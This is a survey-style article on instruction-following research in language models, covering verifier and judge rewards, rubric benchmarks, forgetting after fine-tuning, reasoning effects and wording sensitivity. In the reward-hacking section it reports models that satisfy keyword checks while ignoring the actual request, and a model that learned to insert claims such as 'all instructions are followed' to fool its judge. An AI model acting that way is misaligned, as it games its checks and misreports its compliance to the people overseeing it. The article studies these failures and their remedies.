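Many of the requirements people write have no simple test. A program cannot determine whether a beginner would understand an explanation, whether a tone is friendly, or whether a reply addresses the customer's actual complaint. Researchers often call these soft constraints, and call requirements that code can check, such as word count, hard constraints. They use a language model to judge whether a response meets soft constraints.

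Peng and colleagues tested how well each method works on pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the one that followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in others only soft ones:

| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judging model only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
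| Code for hard, judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The judge was QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length. It did especially badly on keywords and length, probably because language models are bad at counting. The combination was the best method but still picked the right response in fewer than half of the soft cases. A method can score below half with only two options, presumably because rating both responses the same does not count as picking the right one.

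VerIF uses this combination as a reward. Code checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B checks whether the response meets all the soft constraints. Each part gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. The training data had about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints were soft. To avoid impossible combinations of constraints, the researchers had a model describe constraints that existing responses already met.

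Training the SFT version of Tülu 3 with VerIF raised its strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. The official Tülu 3, which had gone through DPO on about 271,000 pairs and then RLVR, scored 79.7%. The VerIF-trained model improved on most of IFEval's categories, including some that were missing from the VerIF data. Although the data contained only single-turn English conversations, the model also got better at following system prompts (33.2% to 54.7% on SysBench) and at the third turn of conversations in several languages (40.3% to 54.0%).

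Peng and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. Without the judge, the IFEval score was 74.7%, the lowest of all the variants, even though IFEval uses only code to check responses. Most of the training constraints were soft, so a reward based on code alone left out most of the data, and this result does not prove that soft constraints teach a model to meet hard ones. When the judge checked every constraint, the score was 81.7%. When code checked the hard constraints and a judge that does not reason at length checked the rest, the score was 76.9%, so the judge's quality matters a great deal.

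QwQ-32B was a good judge but a slow one, needing eight processors and taking up about 80% of the time for each training step. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of its verdicts to replace it. The smaller judge ran on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0%.

### Written rubrics

A judge can evaluate a response more easily when someone has already split the request into separate questions, called a rubric. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta had experts write 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. The criteria for one prompt, about a list of hikes in the Ozarks, include listing five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest, and replacing two trails from an earlier turn. A sample response failed one of the seven criteria because its trail names were bold but not also italicized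 and underlined.

For the benchmark, a response counts only if it meets every criterion, as with prompt-level accuracy in IFEval. OpenAI's o3-mini is the judge. The prompts fall into three categories: single requests with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations with a system prompt. The table shows the results for some leading models of 2025, with reasoning switched on where possible:

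| Model | Single complex request | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

GPT-5 failed about one prompt in five here, compared with one in 25 on IFEval. It would probably do better on everyday requests, because the experts who wrote the prompts kept only those that a model had failed during writing. The judge, o3-mini, also makes mistakes. Its agreement with human experts was 0.723, where 1 is perfect, and a wrong verdict on one criterion can change the result for the whole response.

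Experts cannot write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Training raised the second model's agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's. They then used both models to train Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning. Its average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4 to 58.1, and its score for system prompts rose the most, from 42.4 to 51.5. Its IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, so a company that relies on system prompts would have missed most of the improvement if it had checked only IFEval.

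The researchers rewarded a response only if it met every criterion. When they gave partial credit for each criterion, the average was 53.6. Partial credit helped with earlier instructions (64.4 against 56.4), but the score for single complex requests fell from 60.7 before training to 49.8. This may be because a model can earn most of the reward while always ignoring the hardest criterion. The benchmark gives no partial credit, which also favours the stricter reward.

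### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

In the group of four apologies, "Sorry." got full marks. Pyatkin and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model they had trained with checkers alone. The prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated those five words in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

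This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. To measure how common the problem was, the researchers removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses from 1 to 10. It rated the RLVR-trained model's responses lower than those of the same model before RLVR, on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. Some of that drop is unavoidable, though. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a worse recipe, and a judge that doesn't know about the constraint will rate it lower.

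AlpacaEval is better evidence because its prompts are ordinary requests. The model's score there fell from 33.5 to 21.3, so RLVR also made its answers to such requests worse.

As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model trained on general preferences. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
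- V if V is 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose the full apology for the kettle scores above 7 and "Sorry." scores below. The four rewards are then 2, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the advantages are 1.68, −0.76, −0.76 and −0.15. "Sorry." now becomes slightly less likely, although it meets both constraints.

| Tülu 3 with SFT and DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
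| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RLVR with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| RLVR with checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The remedy restored most of the general quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as only slightly worse at following instructions, which seems inconsistent with the IFBench score. The run with the reward model may also have been shorter, at 1,100 steps, so less training could explain some of the difference.

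VerIF's results suggest that checking soft constraints along with hard ones may protect quality with a smaller tradeoff. The SFT version of Tülu 3 improved its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0 during that training. However, this model had far more room to improve than the one in the table, and a second model that Peng and colleagues trained dropped slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

Models can also learn to fool a judge. Early in He and colleagues' experiments, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it higher marks. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric: that the response contains no odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and that it does not break off before the end. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but the criteria cover only the tricks they had already noticed.

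Training on constraints can also affect unrelated abilities. After Wei, Su and colleagues trained two base models on checkable constraints, the models more often began their answers to mathematics problems with the result instead of working through the steps. They then solved fewer competition problems, even with 32 tries at each. Peng and colleagues trained models that had already been through SFT. Those models' scores rose on ordinary word problems and changed by less than two points on competition problems.

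## What later fine-tuning does to an assistant's command-following

Many companies take a model that already follows instructions and tune it further on their own examples. They usually do this with SFT on a single kind of task, and a few hundred training steps can undo much of what instruction tuning achieved. The amount of damage depends on the training data and on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. Several methods prevent most of the damage but require some extra resources.

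### What a narrowly tuned model stops doing

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models of about four billion parameters: SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. They used two datasets of 9,600 question-answer pairs each, one from technical documents on energy and engineering and the other from biomedical articles that appeared after the models' release. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each dataset for 300 steps, which gave six tuned models.

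After training on the biomedical articles, SmolLM3 answered 21 percentage points more of the test questions correctly, but its IFEval accuracy fell from 71% to 9%. Across the six tuned models, IFEval accuracy fell by 44.9 points on average and by at least 33.3 points in every model. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and coding fell by 28 to 36 points. The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything. A company that tested its tuned model only in this way would miss the losses on the other tests.

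The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. After training, the median response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter telling a friend to vote. The tuned SmolLM3 wrote one sentence instead of a letter and began it with a capital: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

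Length limits were not the main problem. These are the shares of constraints that the models met under the strict check, averaged over the six cases:

| Kind of constraint | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 59.4% | 48.4% |
| Punctuation | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| Upper and lower case | 84.1% | 63.8% |
| Keywords | 81.8% | 50.8% |
| Format, such as sections or lists | 89.8% | 35.2% |
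| Combinations, such as two different answers | 72.9% | 10.4% |
| Content, such as a postscript | 100.0% | 23.6% |
| Fixed opening or ending | 89.7% | 12.8% |

A one-sentence answer can easily avoid commas or stay under a word limit, but it has no room for three sections and a postscript.

A narrowly tuned model may also respond to every input as if it were the task it was trained on. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. They then gave the models IFEval's prompts and counted the responses that acknowledged the prompt was not about food. For Qwen3 8B, the share fell from 99.6% before tuning to 10.7% afterwards, the largest drop of the three. One tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

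That score does not show whether the models met IFEval's constraints. A test using meal descriptions in foreign languages measures command-following more directly, because the prompt required the model to answer in the language of the description. The three models did so 77.3% of the time on average before tuning and 1.9% afterwards. The shop's summariser from the first section could fail in the same way if an employee asked it for a summary in French.

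Tang and colleagues also tested tuned models that other developers had published, including eight for mathematics. They tested these eight on MathIF, a benchmark from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) that combines mathematical problems with instructions about the response. The eight solved more problems than the models they were built from (65.0% against 40.6%) but scored lower on "hard" instruction-following (21.3% against 50.1%). One response gave the correct remainder of a polynomial but called it R, although the prompt required lowercase. Eight models tuned for coding scored 45.1% on IFEval, compared with 75.0% for their parent models.

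### Why command-following suffers most

Shi and colleagues attribute the damage in their experiments to a new habit of giving short, direct answers. Among 60 models tuned with various methods, those whose responses shrank most also tended to lose most on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). On prompts that the original model had got right, the tuned models failed 20% of the time when their response was about as long as the original one, 70% when it was less than a quarter as long, and 49% when it was more than 25% longer. Since longer responses also failed more often, the change in length may be partly a sign of a broader change in how the model responds.

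Short training answers cannot explain every loss of command-following, because the eight mathematics models also lost it after training on written-out reasoning, which is usually long. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on plain documents with no questions or answers. One set had 5,000 invented news passages that changed facts about the world, and the other had 3,226 biomedical documents.

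Training on the news passages cost Qwen2.5 7B about 15 points on IFEval and 25 in mathematics, but at most two on two tests of general reasoning and science questions. To find out why, Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested the base version of each model. Post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining, had mainly improved instruction-following, mathematics and coding. These were also the skills that suffered most from the new training. Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3 8B. On IFEval, all four moved part of the way back towards their base versions:

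| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | After training on the news passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0 | 85.5 | 75.5 |

The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In one case this raised a score. Qwen3 8B did worse than its base version on a set of reasoning tasks (47.4 against 56.5), and training on the news passages brought it up to 53.9. But it also did worse than its base version on a harder version of MMLU, and there the same training lowered its score further, from 34.7 to 26.9. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, since each rests on seven tests and the instruction-tuned score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. The evidence for a drift back is good for command-following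 but weaker for model behaviour in general.

The drift fits the view that instruction tuning partly sets a default, which training on something else can undo. But such drift doesn't always occur. After training on the biomedical documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored the same as before on IFEval, and Qwen3 8B scored 2.4 points higher. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that these documents departed less from what the models already knew. They also chose the learning rate separately for each dataset, and for these two models it was three to four times lower on the biomedical documents, which probably helped.

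### Replaying the original model's answers

One remedy is to keep training the model on general requests while it learns the new task. In the method that gives *InstructReplay* its name, the original model first answers 9,600 general requests, and the software saves the answers. Each training step then uses 32 examples of the new task and 32 saved answers. The total loss is

L = L_task + 0.25 · L_replay

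The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original at every position in the saved answers. If p₀(v) is the probability that the original gives to a token v, and p(v) is the current probability, the penalty at one position is the sum over all tokens of

p₀(v) · log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

Suppose a user asks for a letter, and the original model starts with "Dear" with probability 0.8 and "Please" with probability 0.2. If training on short answers changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.8 · log 8 + 0.2 · log 0.22, or about 1.36. The penalty is zero if the probabilities don't change.

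With replay, the average decline across five general benchmarks was 2.4 points instead of 28.1, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary SFT. Shi and colleagues also applied the extra loss to other text, to find out which part of the method matters:

| Text used for the extra loss | Average change on IFEval |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | −44.9 |
| The answers in the new task's data | −43.3 |
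| Text that the original model generated without a request | −14.2 |
| General requests with answers from an existing dataset | −7.4 |
| General requests with the original model's answers, imitating only the saved tokens | −4.0 |
| General requests with the original model's answers, matching all probabilities | −2.6 |

Protecting the model's behaviour on the new task's answers had almost no effect, although those answers offered only about a tenth as many positions to compare. The fourth and fifth rows use the same requests and the same kind of loss, so most of the difference between them comes from who wrote the replayed answers, because even good answers from another source pull the model towards a different style.

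Replay doubles the number of examples per step, and the saved answers contain roughly ten times as many tokens as the company's own data. For models of this size, replay still takes little computation, at most 2.22 hours of processor time per model on the biomedical data, and the saved answers can be reused for several datasets. The finished model needs no extra computation to run. But the replayed requests covered instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which are much like the tasks in the benchmarks. The experiments do not show whether replay also protects abilities the requests did not cover, such as refusing harmful requests, or whether it works equally well for much larger models.

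### Learning from the model's own attempts

Another option is to replace SFT with reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. SFT used correct answers from a larger Llama model, while reinforcement learning used GRPO with a program that checked the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

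| Trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. SFT used a high learning rate here. At a rate ten times lower, a version of SFT on the initial model's own answers caused less forgetting but did not reach the same score on the trained task, even with more training.

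GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed these differences one at a time. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm that does not compare responses within a group learned less but also forgot little. They conclude that GRPO forgets less mainly because it trains on on-policy data, meaning responses the current model has just written. The model is already fairly likely to produce these responses, so reinforcing them should disturb its other behaviour less than training it to copy text it did not write.

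The responses have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues used SFT on correct answers generated once from the initial model, the model still forgot a lot, but it forgot little or nothing when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A single set of saved answers was enough in *InstructReplay*, but those answers were to general requests and were meant to preserve existing behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' test, the saved answers were the training data for the new task, and nothing preserved the rest of the model's behaviour.

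Reinforcement learning needs a way to score responses, and the model has to generate many of them during training. This training can also make answers to ordinary requests worse, as the previous section described.

For plain documents there is usually nothing to score. Having the model rephrase the documents before training on them did not help in Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests, and Qwen3 8B's IFEval score fell to 49.9, compared with 75.5 after ordinary training. Their own method, a form of context distillation, worked much better. A frozen copy of the model predicts a sentence given the preceding part of the document, and the model in training learns to make the same predictions without that part. It has to learn the facts to do this, but the predictions it copies come from an earlier version of the model.

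On the news passages, this method raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on questions about the new facts from 15.5 to 44.2 and lowered its IFEval score only from 80.7 to 77.7. Ordinary training, at the learning rate that taught the model the most facts, resulted in scores of 40.9 on the questions and 65.8 on IFEval. The method requires running two copies of the model over each document, but neither has to generate text.

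### Taking smaller steps

The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, instead vary the rate during training. They prove an upper limit on how much a model can forget in one step, and for small steps this limit is roughly proportional to

η · √L

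where η is the learning rate and L is the current loss on the new data. The risk is therefore greatest when the loss is high, as at the start of training. Their method, FINCH, keeps the product constant by setting η = κ / √L, with a constant κ. A loss of 4 gives half the rate of a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 gives twice the rate, up to a fixed maximum.

They tested it by teaching Qwen3 4B facts about 200 invented authors. Before training, the model answered 53.5% of the multiple-choice questions about them correctly:

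| Method | Correct answers about the authors | Change on IFEval | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8% | +3.1 | −3.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.1 | −9.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Ordinary SFT lowered Llama 3 8B's IFEval score by 21.7 points, while FINCH left it unchanged. FINCH adds almost no computation to a training run, but a developer has to try several values of κ. The proof gives only an upper limit, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from these experiments.

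LoRA saves compute by training few parameters, but it doesn't reliably protect command-following. It hardly helped in the table above. On the news passages, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's drop on IFEval from 14.9 points to 4.8, though the model learned fewer of the new facts. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, it halved the average decline on general benchmarks, but the models learned only a third as much as with full SFT.

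### Keeping both models

A company that has already tuned a model can combine it with the original model without changing the tuned one. In Tang and colleagues' method, the tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

In the nutrition test, the original models acknowledged 98.0% of the non-food inputs when they were given the tuned models' answers. Their average error on English meals was 18.4, close to the tuned models' 16.4 and far below the 35.3 they had without those answers. In mathematics, the combination solved 64.0% of the MathIF problems and scored 45.8% on hard instruction-following, so it kept nearly all the mathematical skill and most of the instruction-following ability. Running a model twice did not have the same effect, since the tuned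 nutrition models acknowledged only 17.9% of the non-food inputs when they revised their own answers.

The method needs no training or access to a model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made smaller errors when it received answers from a tuned Qwen3 4B than either model did alone. But every request needs two answers, one after the other, and the added cost and delay may cancel much of the saving from a small specialist model. The original model also has to be good enough to apply the user's rules to another model's answer. When the original models had 7 billion parameters, the combination scored 7.5 points below them on hard instruction-following, often because it returned only the final result and left out required words or sections. With 32-billion-parameter models, the gap was 1.8 points.

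### Whether long reasoning helps obedience

Developers increasingly train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Using MathIF, Fu and colleagues found that this training often makes models worse at following instructions. This happened whether models learned long reasoning by imitation or through reinforcement learning, and it was worse when they generated more text. Simple fixes restored some instruction-following but weakened the reasoning. The eight mathematics models that Tang and colleagues tested have the same problem.

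Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Instruction Gap*. They work for Yellow.ai, which sells AI assistants to businesses, and tested 13 model configurations on 600 business queries. Each model received instructions for a role such as IT support agent, and reference texts to answer from. Claude 4 Sonnet counted violations of the instructions on format, tone, permitted subjects and procedure. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, had the fewest violations, with 660. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,202 with its thinking mode off and 1,094 with it on, a reduction of 9%.

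The results of Tripathi and colleagues do not support their claim that thinking models consistently did better. Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking had 731 violations and GPT-4.1 had 782, fewer than the reasoning models o4-mini (812) and DeepSeek R1 (1,061). Claude 4 Sonnet also judged its own responses. Only the comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking isolates the effect of thinking, and the benefit there is modest.

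These results can both hold because the two studies measure different things. MathIF shows what happens to models after training for reasoning. Comparing Gemini with its thinking mode on and off shows whether reasoning before an answer helps an already trained model. This comparison would not reveal whether that training had made the model worse at following instructions in both modes.

The kind of instruction also matters. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the share of prompts with every constraint met fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose 5.3 points for constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of a response, and fell 8.5 points for those that depend on exact form, where one stray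 character means failure.

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after looking at the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in Qwen3 alone is weak evidence. But the same pattern appeared with the same groups in four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. Thinking raised compliance with the first group by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered it for the second by 5.3 to 9.6. Overall, three of the four Hunyuan models did better with thinking and one did about the same, so the net effect depends on both the model and the mix of constraints.

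Longer answers account for part of the loss in following rules about exact form, since they leave more room for mistakes. Among pairs of responses with similar lengths, the loss was only about 2 points. Failing to consider the rule is a less likely cause, because the reasoning often addressed the rule that the final answer then broke.

This could explain much of the disagreement. A single capital letter breaks a rule such as "use only lowercase", while a support agent has to keep track of several instructions and a reference text at once, which reasoning may make easier. Nobody has tested this explanation on both benchmarks with the same models. A company can check whether reasoning helps with its own prompt by running the same requests with and without it and comparing the errors by type of rule.

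Reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning much less reliably than instructions about their final response. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six reasoning models on six types of instruction, applied either to the reasoning or to the final response. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the response and 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. If the shop told its assistant to leave out customers' names, the assistant might omit them from the summary but include them in its reasoning, which would matter if the shop displayed or stored that reasoning.

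## How much the wording of an instruction matters

A reliable assistant should respond equally well however a request is phrased, but the quality of early instruction-tuned models' responses varied widely with wording. The average scores of newer models depend much less on wording, though rewording a prompt still turns some successes into failures. Typing errors usually reduce accuracy more than rephrasing does.

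### A measure of wording sensitivity

Wording sensitivity is how much a model's performance varies when the same request is phrased or formatted differently. A common measure is the standard deviation. If a model scores a₁, a₂ and so on with K phrasings of one instruction, and ā is the average of those scores, the sensitivity is

S = √( [ (a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … ] / (K − 1) )

Suppose that the shop tries five phrasings on the same 100 complaints and counts the summaries with exactly two sentences. The numbers are invented:

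| Instruction | Correct summaries | Difference from average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this complaint in two sentences. | 90 | +4 | 16 |
| Write a two-sentence summary of this complaint. | 92 | +6 | 36 |
| Sum up the complaint below. Use two sentences. | 88 | +2 | 4 |
| In two sentences, what is this customer unhappy about? | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| tl;dr, 2 sentences | 74 | −12 | 144 |

The average is 86 and the squared differences from it add up to 200, so S is √(200/4), or about 7.1 points. Some studies instead report the gap between the best and worst phrasing, which is 18 points here. That gap can grow but never shrink as researchers try more phrasings, so it is hard to compare between studies. If the software picks tokens at random, the scores would vary somewhat even with five copies of the same prompt.

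### Early findings

GPT-3's few-shot performance varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples, according to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026). Instruction-tuned models can still respond differently when the phrasing or the requested output format changes.

Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting alone. Their method, FormatSpread, varies details such as capital letters, spacing and the characters that separate parts of a prompt. Sadrieh's review of this research reports that two formats with the same meaning led to accuracies as much as 76 points apart. Sun and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models consistently did worse on valid instructions when the phrasing was absent from their training. Tuning had apparently taught the models to follow instructions in general but also, to some extent, to rely on particular phrasings.

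Larger models were not always more consistent across phrasings. When Cao and colleagues compared phrasings on the chat versions of Llama 2, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.38% with the worst phrasings and 54.86% with the best. Its standard deviation was slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's, at 0.156 against 0.133.

### When the scoring is at fault

Some of this sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they often compared only the probabilities of the answer options. In other tests, a program searched the response for an answer in a fixed form. Both methods can mark a model wrong when a new template leads it to word the correct answer differently.

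Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the answers with rigid methods where possible, and also with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's rigid scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

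Carefully written code can score answers as fairly as a judging model. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, scores from both methods varied little with the wording of the instruction.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers take this as further evidence of robustness, but changing the template affected correctness for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it affected correctness for 48% of questions. The models always picked the most likely token, so randomness is unlikely to explain these differences.

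Average scores can hide such changes. If one phrasing works for complaint A but not B, and another works for B but not A, both score 50% and appear equally good. Sadrieh measured how common this is with the formula

1 − (gap between the phrasings' average scores) / (average gap for a single example)

where each gap is between the best and worst phrasing. The result is 0 if the same phrasings are best and worst for every example, and 1 in the case of complaints A and B. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it averaged 0.54. More than half of the variation on single examples therefore had nothing to do with some phrasings being better overall, and choosing the best phrasing for the whole dataset could not have removed it.

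As with IFEval's strict and loose checks, which score is fairer depends on who uses the answer. If the shop's software accepts only "B", an answer of "(2)" is a real failure.

### Ten versions of the same request

IFEval++, which Dong and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests whether a model meets exact constraints in every version of a request. In a pilot experiment, the team varied the length limits in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3 8B was highly sensitive to the number. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make it fail many prompts it had passed.

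For the full benchmark, they used a language model to write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Take a request for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words:

- Three variants reword the request and leave its meaning unchanged.
- Three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraints.
- Three change the constraint, for instance to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no such setting, as with a request for output in JSON (a data format), they change the task instead.

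GPT-5-mini, given the code of the checking programs in its prompt, then screened the variants for errors. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts. The researchers also repaired some of IFEval's own prompts, including one that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas.

They tested 46 models and scored them with reliable@10, the share of cases in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. Reliable@4 covers the original and the three variants of one kind. These are the results for the best commercial model and the two models with the largest relative drops among commercial and open models:

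| | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95.9% | 61.6% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 48.4% | 41.4% |
| Original and three added requirements | 86.5% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Original and three changed constraints or tasks | 88.7% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 27.9% | 22.2% |
| Relative drop from original to all ten | 18.3% | 54.7% | 61.8% |

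GPT-5's relative drop of 18.3% overstates the effect of wording, because only the rewordings leave the task unchanged. Other variants change the constraint itself. For example, "around 450 words" is harder to meet than "at least 400 words" because a response can also be too long. GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one of the nine variants in 17.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% when only the three rewordings are counted.

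Requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt also lowers its score by chance. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures cluster on certain prompts. It still passed some versions of a case and failed others, because its score would have stayed at 95.9% if it had failed the same cases in every version. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures cluster even more, since independent tries would give it a score below 1%.

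For four open models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times with random token choice. In the test with ten versions, the software always picked the most likely token:

| Model | One try | Same prompt, all ten tries | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

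Changing the prompt therefore caused more failures than repeating it, though repetition alone also caused some. The comparison did not include GPT-5, so some of its failures on reworded prompts may be due to randomness.

A good score on single prompts did not guarantee consistency. Of the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10.

### Three attempts to make compliance steadier

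Dong and colleagues first tried to predict which prompts a model would follow, so that software could choose a better version beforehand. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3 8B's stated confidence scored 0.549, and the probability it assigned to the prompt's text scored 0.497. A linear probe on the model's internal state scored 0.757, which is clearly better than guessing but too inaccurate to rely on.

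The researchers then tuned Qwen2.5 7B for 312 steps. Training on Alpaca's general instructions slightly lowered the model's reliable@10. Training on new variants of IFEval prompts, with responses from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks, raised the score from about 35% to over 45%. But these variants came from the same prompts as the test, and they removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may not carry over to unrelated requests.

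The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and have a program pick one that passed. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3 4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses. The shop could use this method for a word limit, but it would need a judging model to check for a friendly tone. More reasoning before the answer usually helped too, especially with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

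### Tuning with one fixed instruction

Companies that tune a model for one task often use the same instruction in every training example. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that this made small models less dependent on the instruction's exact wording, although the reverse might be expected.

Choi trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to decide whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used a single instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models with ten other phrasings, ranking 100 passages for each query by how strongly the model favoured the label "Relevant" over "Irrelevant". Each ranking's score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top.

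Before this training, Qwen3 1.7B scored between 20.0 and 47.5, depending on the phrasing. The table shows the standard deviation across the ten phrasings:

| Model | Before training | After training, short instruction | After training, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
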